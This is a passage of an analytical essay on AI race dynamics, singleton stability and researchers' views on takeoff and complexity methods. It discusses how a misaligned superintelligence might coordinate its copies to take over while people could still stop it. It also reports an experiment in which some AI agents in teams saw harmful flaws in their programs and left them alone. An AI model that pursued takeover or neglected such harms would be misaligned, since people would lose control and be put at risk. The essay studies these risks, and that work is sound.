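A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect some rival to disable its project, and may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the situation, but they want states to make it more stable. States could agree on which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish ordinary AI services from projects aimed at superintelligence.

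For this to work, rivals have to notice the project in time. They would probably notice an enormous new data center. An intelligence explosion driven by better software would be easier to miss, because it could happen on computers a company already used to serve its customers. If research ran at many times its normal speed, a government might have only a few weeks between the first clear warning and the end of the race.

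Fear that one country will dominate can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its AI. It cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralize nuclear forces. Other analysts think spying would make any lead temporary. But leaders who feared losing their nuclear deterrent might still be quick to fire in a crisis. A rival's AI is also harder to assess than its missiles, so two governments could both go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears by racing.

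*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the leader could reassure its rivals. The leader needs to do so because a rival that expected to lose its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to stop it. The leader could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for an AI's behavior or limit how officials may use the AI.

### Is holding back ever safe?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. But if spies can get into the American project, rivals will keep up with it, and if they can't, rivals may attack it.

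The project would be safe from attack if rivals did not understand its importance, but then there would be no race to win. It would also be safe if it stayed secret, but Katzke and Futerman think its demand for energy and equipment would reveal it. Rivals might also hold off on attacking because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety. An AI able to overpower every army and every other AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving its makers little time to learn how to control it.

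They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, about 11 percent.

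That threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 and racing together were worth 5, q would have to be above 83 percent. The race model of Han and colleagues shows the same problem. With a speed of 1.5 and a chance of disaster between 67 and 78 percent, being careful is the best response to a careful rival, so the developers face a trust dilemma. Carelessness still spreads, because a careful developer gets nothing against a careless rival.

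States can raise q by checking what their rivals are doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because the leading companies now sell general models to the public and also use AI to speed up their own research. Inspectors might find both activities in one building.

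A race between states could therefore end with one of them dominant, with an AI that nobody controls, or with a war started by a state that saw itself falling behind. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay by a forecaster, estimates the odds of a similar set of outcomes. It gives the leading project a two-thirds chance of trying for dominance, and gives such an attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Otherwise the project seeks a settlement among several powers, which has a three-in-four chance of avoiding one. Together, these estimates put the chance of a catastrophe at 58 percent.

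These are one person's judgments, but they show how much could depend on whether the leader bids for dominance. If the chance of a bid fell from two thirds to one half, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 42 to 50 percent. The leader's decision depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

Even if one actor were certain to dominate, rivals' reactions could affect which actor it was. Fear of sabotage favors projects that are secret, heavily guarded or very fast. Outsiders would find it hard to check the safety of any of these.

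### A dominant actor with many parts

A dominant AI would probably run as many copies, perhaps the 100 million that Davidson estimated. Knowing how one copy behaves alone may not be enough to predict what they all do together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams based on the same AI model. In the basic arrangement, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Anthropic models.

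One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

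In another task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. At most 5 percent of the 50 were supposed to contain misinformation, and together they had to attract at least 5 million views. Meeting both requirements was impossible too, because most of the popular articles were false.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than the single agents. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of accurate articles in the second.

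| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tested only single agents, or tested teams on only one task, could not have predicted this.

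Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another AI model read each run's records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harmful, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents saw a problem and left it alone because it lay outside their assigned part. On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the five models, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after accounting for these three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

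Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined two changes: the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Teams with both changes matched single agents on the sepsis task and came within a few points of them on the news task, except for Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind.

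A third set of tasks involved writing consulting proposals, some for dubious purposes such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

The agents in each team had the same training and goals, but the results depended on how the team was organized. This is evidence against the premise that a dominant actor's goals alone determine what happens. The evidence is limited because the teams had about ten members, every model was a version of Claude, and the comparison treats the single agent's trade-off as the right one.

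A dominant state or company is still made up of people. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their own country. They could stage a coup, so whether a democratic government won the race might matter less than who inside it controlled the AI.

### Would a singleton hold together?

A singleton could lose its unity if its parts came to want different things. Bostrom thinks a singleton might still be permanently stable if its surveillance and other security technology were good enough to stop any internal challenge.

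*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report, explains how this could work with AI. Human institutions change partly because their members have goals of their own and eventually die. An institution run by AI could store an exact description of its goals, or whole minds that understood them, and keep copies in many places. Digital error correction could preserve this information for millions of years.

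The AIs doing the work might still drift away from these goals as they learned. The institution could regularly restore them to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, describe the situation to them in different ways, and have them debate it. If drift were random, a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different experiences would cancel most of it. An extremely cautious institution could even forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values, or stop technological progress altogether. According to the report, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

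This conclusion is about what would be possible, and it assumes that people have learned how to give AIs the goals they intend. The remedies also depend on how drift spreads. Suppose that one copy in a million acquires a habit that leads the institution to copy it 1 percent more often than the others in each work cycle. After about 1,400 cycles, copies with the habit would be as common as copies without it. If the institution restored all its copies every 100 cycles, those with the habit would never exceed about three in a million. An evolutionary game model is a natural way to work out how often to reset the copies, which someone planning a singleton would want to know even if nobody else could use the answer.

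Distance makes the resets harder. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so copies there would have to act without waiting for instructions.

A singleton would also lack the outside pressure that now corrects states. Bostrom notes that a badly run country may fall behind competitors, lose people to emigration, or learn from more successful neighbors. Because a singleton has no neighbors, a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, and their interaction would then affect how well it corrected its mistakes.

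But the more stable a singleton is, the more the race before it matters. The effects of a hurried start might fade if the winner later revised its goals, but they would last if it kept the same goals for millions of years.

### What if nobody could make it safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares's view that every possible winner would fail at alignment is a strong reply to most of this, because if they are right, the race affects only when the disaster happens.

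The reply can be added to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues with one extra number, q, the chance that an AI built with complete precautions turns out well. They assume that q is 1. If it is lower, the winner's AI turns out well with probability q × s, where s is the winner's safety level. The teams still choose the same s, because q reduces the gain and the loss from cutting corners in the same proportion. The table uses the case where μ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. In a race between two teams, each chooses complete safety, and in a race between five, each chooses a safety level of 0.4.

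| Chance that full precautions work (q) | Good outcome with 2 teams | Good outcome with 5 teams | Cost of the extra competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

If q is close to zero, the number of competitors hardly matters, and someone convinced that q is that low can reasonably ignore the race. But technical work on alignment is valuable only if it can raise q, and the higher q is, the more competition reduces the chance of a good outcome. Raising q from 1 to 50 percent adds 49 points to that chance with two teams and fewer than 20 with five. Pessimism about alignment is therefore a poor reason to study alignment and ignore competition.

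If researchers found a way to align AI that took almost no time to apply, even a reckless team would use it, and competition would no longer reduce safety. Who won could still matter, because different winners might have different goals.

The date superintelligence arrives can matter too. Suppose q starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with each year of research. A race that brings superintelligence forward by four years then lowers the chance of a good outcome by up to 20 percentage points. Even if q never rises, people lose those four years when disaster comes earlier, though this loss is small compared with humanity's whole future.

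The reply also applies to the dominant actor's internal problems. In the sepsis experiment, one appointed programmer and one document repaired most of the damage. A superintelligence could run millions of such experiments on its own copies and keep the arrangements that worked. If its goals were hostile to people, better organization would only make it more effective.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's team failures would persist after a takeover. It is less convincing for the takeover itself, because an AI would need to coordinate its copies well while people could still stop it. An early system that organized its copies badly might reveal its intentions, and its developers could use models of AI teams to look for signs of this.

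### When the argument for irrelevance is sound

The argument succeeds if all of these conditions hold:

1. One actor will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its rivals do to slow, rob, attack or bargain with it.
2. Every actor that could win would bring about the same long-run outcome, however careful it was and whenever it finished.
3. The winner will use its advantage to keep control, so that no later balance of power or second transition changes the outcome.
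4. Interaction among the AIs or people inside the winner will not change the outcome either.

The first condition is stronger than a forecast that some actor will probably win. In feedback models such as RAND's, dominance depends partly on how rivals copy and respond. Rivals can also affect the result by threatening sabotage. Anyone who thinks a treaty could prevent superintelligence also rejects this condition.

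The second condition holds if nobody can align a superintelligence, or if alignment is so easy that everyone does it and all the possible winners want much the same things. Between these extremes, competition affects the outcome by changing who wins or how careful the winner is. So only someone with very confident views about alignment can rely on this condition.

The third is plausible for a misaligned AI, which would have little reason to give power back. It is less certain for a democratic state, which might keep its advantage in reserve, as the United States largely did with its nuclear monopoly.

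The fourth is also easier to accept for a single AI than for a government. But it doesn't require the winner to be perfectly unified. If no faction inside a misaligned AI cared about people, its internal politics could determine what it built without affecting whether anyone survived.

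## Do beliefs about takeoff predict interest in complexity methods?

Someone who accepts all four conditions has little reason to build system-level models, and someone who doubts them has more. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff might therefore ignore complexity methods (agent-based, network, evolutionary and feedback models), while those who expect a slow one take them up. No published survey appears to have asked AI risk researchers about both takeoff and the methods they prefer. The evidence comes from surveys that ask about only one of the two and from the reasons researchers give for their own choices.

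### Surveys that cover half of the question

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) came closest to measuring belief in a decisive strategic advantage. The survey was sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at organizations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each of five explanations, plus "other scenarios".

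In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. The other four named scenarios were several AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five and 20 percent for "other scenarios". So in 2020 these researchers, as a group, considered sudden dominance by one AI about as likely as each of the other four.

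The respondents disagreed a good deal. A quarter put the "Superintelligence" scenario at 5 percent or less and a quarter at 20 percent or more, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. But they had not split into camps. If each respondent had been certain of one scenario, with equal numbers behind each of the six, answers would have differed from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The actual figure was 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario.

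Respondents also rated their confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People this unsure of an estimate seem unlikely to have chosen a research method because of it, although a researcher has to act on some guess.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that this may not reflect doubts about fast takeoff, because they might have come to expect some other catastrophe first. One of the researchers told a reader that the survey was meant to find out what people expected to go wrong, not what they thought should be done about it. The survey therefore provides no evidence about methods.

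Surveys of the wider field have a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, covered both intelligence explosions and the priority of safety research, and 47 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70 percent did. But the definition of safety research included everything from formal proofs about software to policy studies, so someone who wanted more network models would have given the same answer as someone who wanted more work on aligning a single superintelligence.

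In *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, universities and civil society rated 105 areas of technical safety research for importance and tractability, but they weren't also asked about takeoff. The ratings therefore can't show whether beliefs about takeoff predict which methods people favor.

### Where beliefs about AI come from

Newer studies of expert disagreement suggest that experts who share one belief about AI tend to share others. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, and usually thought the risks of catastrophe were exaggerated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research.

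Field contacted 1,090 people, and a tenth replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program. The clusters may therefore reflect differences between safety researchers and everyone else more than disagreements among people who study AI risk. Field also did not ask about takeoff speed.

A person's workplace may matter as well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth. Several interviewees said their colleagues held similar views.

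The interviewees had explanations for this. One said that an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had watched progress overturn one skeptical argument after another. Some said that firm believers leave universities to join the companies, and others that companies have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence about possible causes than about how common each view is.

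These findings make it harder to tell whether beliefs about takeoff affect interest in complexity methods, because many people who use those methods work in universities. If working in a university makes people both more skeptical of explosive growth and more interested in interdisciplinary modeling, the skepticism and the interest would go together even if neither caused the other.

### Reasons researchers give

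The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes the connection most directly. His *AI Governance* (2020) describes three perspectives on the future of AI. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI vastly more capable than people, and the ecology perspective on a diverse population of AI agents, services and firms. The third treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes economies and armies even if no individual system is very powerful.

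Dafoe argues that the more someone worries about a machine gaining a decisive strategic advantage through rapid self-improvement that begins soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. Someone more worried about the risks described by the other two perspectives needs to understand social systems and work with social scientists. Because he is unsure which dynamics will matter most, he recommends a mixed portfolio of research.

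This advice concerns what beliefs should imply and doesn't show that researchers follow it. Dafoe suggests that another reason people concerned about existential risk favor the superintelligence perspective is that it offers the most novel and concrete story of how humanity could lose all power. Such a story could attract people who have no settled view on takeoff.

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core of a research group at Charles University in Prague that studies alignment as a problem of complex systems. The group's 2022 founding statement, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, starts from the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI, or companies and governments. Most research concentrates on one boundary and assumes the others can be handled separately, but the group thinks it quite likely that the problems interact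 strongly. One of its three planned projects concerned "ecosystems" of AI services in which no single agent has enough power to take over.

The statement mentions takeoff only in a footnote, but the subject comes up much more in the discussion underneath it. Yudkowsky objected there that the boundary between developers and one AI is far harder and more lethal than any other. He complained that nobody knew how to solve the technical problem and that people were turning to easier ones, but he did not mention the speed of takeoff.

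Kulveit replied that Yudkowsky thought in terms of sudden jumps, whereas he himself expected mostly continuous change. He wrote that "continuity will usually mean no one gets a decisive advantage", because the most powerful AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world. He said he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he expected sudden jumps. This is the clearest case of a complexity researcher who gives takeoff as a reason for their interest in these methods.

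Other readers doubted that takeoff was the real source of the disagreement. One who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did said that continuity was not the crux. Another objected that Kulveit had combined claims that could be true independently of each other. For example, takeoff might be slow even if no AI were both safe enough to use and capable enough to help with alignment.

Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, gives a different reason for using complexity research, which is that society is building AI into its central functions so quickly that effects will emerge from the whole system. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes a framework for "structural risk", meaning harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, not from one person's malice or mistake. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, new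 kinds of warfare and climate change without any single culprit. Someone could accept Kilian's reason whatever they thought about an intelligence explosion, provided the explosion left enough time for AI to spread.

Studying organizations can also lead people to want complexity methods. Safety engineers who work on aircraft, hospitals and power plants have learned that accidents often result from a combination of budgets, deadlines, inspections and habits rather than a single root cause. An AI company is the same kind of organization, and its safety depends on the same pressures before takeoff, whether it is fast or slow. On this reasoning, researchers should spread their effort over several approaches because they can't settle the takeoff question first.

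Some of the skeptics don't mention takeoff either. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023) is a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka started from the view that "complex-systems type thinking is usually a trap". He had worked hard several times to understand papers in the field and concluded that they had no real content. He also suspected that interdisciplinary researchers lack the shared methods that let other scientists settle arguments.

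Nora Ammann agreed that some of the work is hollow, but said the better work shares methods inherited from physics, network science and the study of dynamical systems. She also thought it better explains how an agent and its surroundings affect each other, which researchers miss if they hold the surroundings fixed. Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, describes a similar mixture of attraction and frustration, and complains that people in the field never explain plainly what it is about.

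If takeoff beliefs were the main cause, we would expect more skeptics to say that there won't be time for the models to matter. But researchers may not state all their reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions they studied, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but often left out their values and definitions. If researchers write the way these guests talk, their published reasons will understate the role of values more than the role of takeoff beliefs.

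### People who do not fit

Several prominent people hold the wrong combination of beliefs and interests for the simple claim.

Bostrom wrote the standard account of decisive strategic advantage, and he also helped build the race model with many competing teams. Dafoe points to an essay Bostrom wrote in 2004, a decade before *Superintelligence*, about how competition could spread forms of life that had lost what people value. These interests are compatible, because only someone almost certain of early dominance would have reason to ignore the alternatives.

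Christiano is a harder case because he expected a slow takeoff and several competing powers but worked mainly on technical alignment. His essay *What failure looks like* is the source of two scenarios in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, influence-seeking AIs and easily measured goals. His argument with Critch suggests that he chose alignment over complexity methods because he thought competition would do far less harm if each AI reliably served its owners, rather than because of how many actors he expected.

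The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers very soon, followed by a fast takeoff, yet it still studies rivalry. Short timelines don't imply a fast takeoff, since AI could reach the human level next year and then improve slowly, but this group expects both. Its scenario AI 2027 describes a race between American and Chinese developers, and Kokotajlo had earlier modeled projects that hoard or publish ideas. This work involves a handful of actors rather than large populations or networks.

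Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that research should prioritize unified agents over Drexler's AI services. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a guide to AI safety research, now lists him among people looking for alternatives to agent-level models of alignment, with work on a theory of agency that would apply at every scale. He may have changed his mind about which kind of AI is coming, or he may want a better theory of agency, which would be useful in either case.

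People who reject early dominance also draw different conclusions from that belief. According to Koçak and colleagues, Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, and concluded that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Hanson drew a similar conclusion from his doubts about a local intelligence explosion. Kulveit instead used the same premise to argue for studying AI ecosystems.

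Being interested in many-actor questions is also different from using complexity methods. Critch made his case mainly through stories, Drexler called for studies of interacting services but did not model them, and Kasirzadeh illustrated her theory with a thought experiment. Sytsma, by contrast, ran thousands of simulations to find out when one bloc would pull irreversibly ahead. A belief in several lasting powers may predict a researcher's questions fairly well but their methods poorly.

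The two kinds of question can even overlap. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI is structural. He points out that Yudkowsky's own stories of disaster involve developers racing each other and teams finding excuses to cut corners.

### Other explanations

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh offers two explanations for a related fact, that research on existential risk and research on AI's social harms have developed separately. The first is that people who wrote about existential risk often thought, out of habit, in terms of reinforcement learning, in which one agent acts on an environment and receives rewards. In such a model, rival companies, governments and other AIs are part of the environment. A researcher who starts there will ask what the agent wants, however long takeoff is likely to last.

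Kasirzadeh's other explanation is a difference in worldview. Prominent writers on existential risk have often been associated with rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism, which people who study social harms may find objectionable or irrelevant. This could keep sociologists, economists and ecologists, and their methods, out of the field. She says that researchers rarely use systems analysis to develop scenarios of existential risk. She does not claim that either factor explains this neglect of complexity methods, but both could easily contribute to it.

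A simpler explanation for interest in complexity methods is that people tend to recommend the tools they know. Jan Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and a background in complex networks, and he modeled the spread of COVID-19 during the pandemic, according to his profile at MATS, a research training program. *What complexity science and simulation have to offer* is by an advocate who had spent several years building computer simulations and warned readers that the essay concentrated on them for that reason.

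Yudkowsky's objection to the Prague group contains a less flattering explanation. He thinks that people who understand how hard the technical problem is have gone quiet because they don't know what to do, and that those who are still eager choose work that looks less hopeless. On this account, people become interested in interaction among people and institutions because they underestimate how hard alignment is. This can't be the whole explanation, since someone could believe that alignment is extremely hard and conclude that only an international agreement would help, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares came to argue.

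Training in a method might also shape beliefs about takeoff. Kulveit suspected that intuitions about continuity come from "how people do maths" more than from observing the world. Someone who has spent years modeling economies is used to shortages, delays and rivals who respond, and may find a sudden takeover hard to imagine. It may be easy to imagine for someone who has spent years working on algorithms and has seen a small change make a program suddenly work. Each would then choose a forecast that suits the method they already know. But training in complexity methods can also lead people to expect sharp jumps. Physicists who study phase changes and epidemics, for example, regularly work with thresholds.

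Researchers' training alone could make their beliefs about takeoff look like a cause of their interest in complexity methods. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between those trained in computer science and those trained in economics. Within each group, the share interested in complexity methods is the same whatever people think about takeoff.

| Training | Expect a fast takeoff | Of these, interested in complexity methods | Expect a slow takeoff | Of these, interested in complexity methods |
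|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Economics | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Everyone | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |

A survey that did not account for respondents' training would find that people who expect a slow takeoff were two and a half times as likely to be interested in complexity methods as people who expect a fast one. But persuading a computer scientist that takeoff will be slow would not change their interest.

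### A survey that could separate them

A useful survey would ask about takeoff in numbers, because "slow" can mean months to one researcher and decades to another. Respondents would estimate how long AI will take to get from roughly human level to far beyond it, how far behind the runner-up will be, and how likely one actor is to become able to dominate. A separate question would cover when they expect human-level AI to arrive.

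To measure interest in methods, the survey could have each person divide an imaginary budget among technical alignment of single systems, tests of AI abilities, agent-based models, network models, evolutionary games, feedback models and institutional research. It could also ask which of these they had used in the past three years, since praising a method takes less effort than learning it. Further questions would cover their degree, the methods they knew before they became interested in AI risk, their workplace, their sympathy with longtermism, how hard they think alignment is, and how much they trust the results of each method.

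The explanations then make different predictions.

| Explanation | What the survey should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Takeoff beliefs drive interest | People with the same training spend less on complexity methods if they expect early dominance |
| Agent-centered habits | A background in reinforcement learning predicts less spending on them at every expected speed of takeoff |
| Worldview | Attitudes to longtermism and similar outlooks predict spending after allowing for training and forecasts |
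| Doubts about quality | Trust in a method's results predicts spending on it better than takeoff beliefs do |
| Beliefs about alignment | People who think alignment is the bottleneck favor technical work even if they expect many powers |
| Method shapes belief | People change their takeoff forecasts after they learn a new method |

A single questionnaire could not show whether beliefs about takeoff affect interest in complexity methods or the reverse, so the survey would need an experiment. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings about AI and recorded their opinions before and after. Researchers could do the same with one strong argument for a fast takeoff and one for a slow takeoff, then see whether people who changed their forecasts also changed their budgets. To test the reverse, they could randomly assign volunteers to a week's course in either agent-based modeling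 or examining the internals of neural networks, and ask about takeoff again some months later.

A short reading might not change experienced researchers' forecasts. Kulveit thinks that intuitions about continuity rest on a lifetime of technical reasoning and that clever people can reinterpret any single piece of evidence to fit their views. If nobody's forecast changed, the experiment couldn't show whether forecasts affect interest in complexity methods, and the organizers might do better to study students who have not yet chosen a field.

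Sample size would be a serious difficulty. The survey would need about 85 replies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between takeoff forecasts and spending, and about 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2. Clarke and colleagues received 75 replies. Getting 85 or 194 would mean inviting about 150 or 350 people at their response rate of 56 percent, and about 850 or 1,940 at Field's rate of 10 percent. Separating six explanations would take even more replies.

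Shallow Review estimates that only five to ten full-time equivalents work on alternatives to agent-level alignment. A comparison of complexity researchers with everyone else would therefore depend on a few individuals, so the survey should measure how interested each respondent is in complexity methods. It should also include people who model epidemics, ecosystems and financial crises but don't work on AI. If many of them expected a fast takeoff, that would count against the idea that method shapes belief, and their reasons for staying out of AI risk might reveal more than the reasons of those who joined.

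*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts, including people from both universities and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Surveying the same panel each year would also let researchers track changes of mind. Many forecasters moved their predicted dates for superhuman AI much earlier during 2026. If forecasts drive the choice of methods, the people who changed their forecasts most should also be the ones who changed what they work on, and researchers could compare the dates of the two changes to see which came first.
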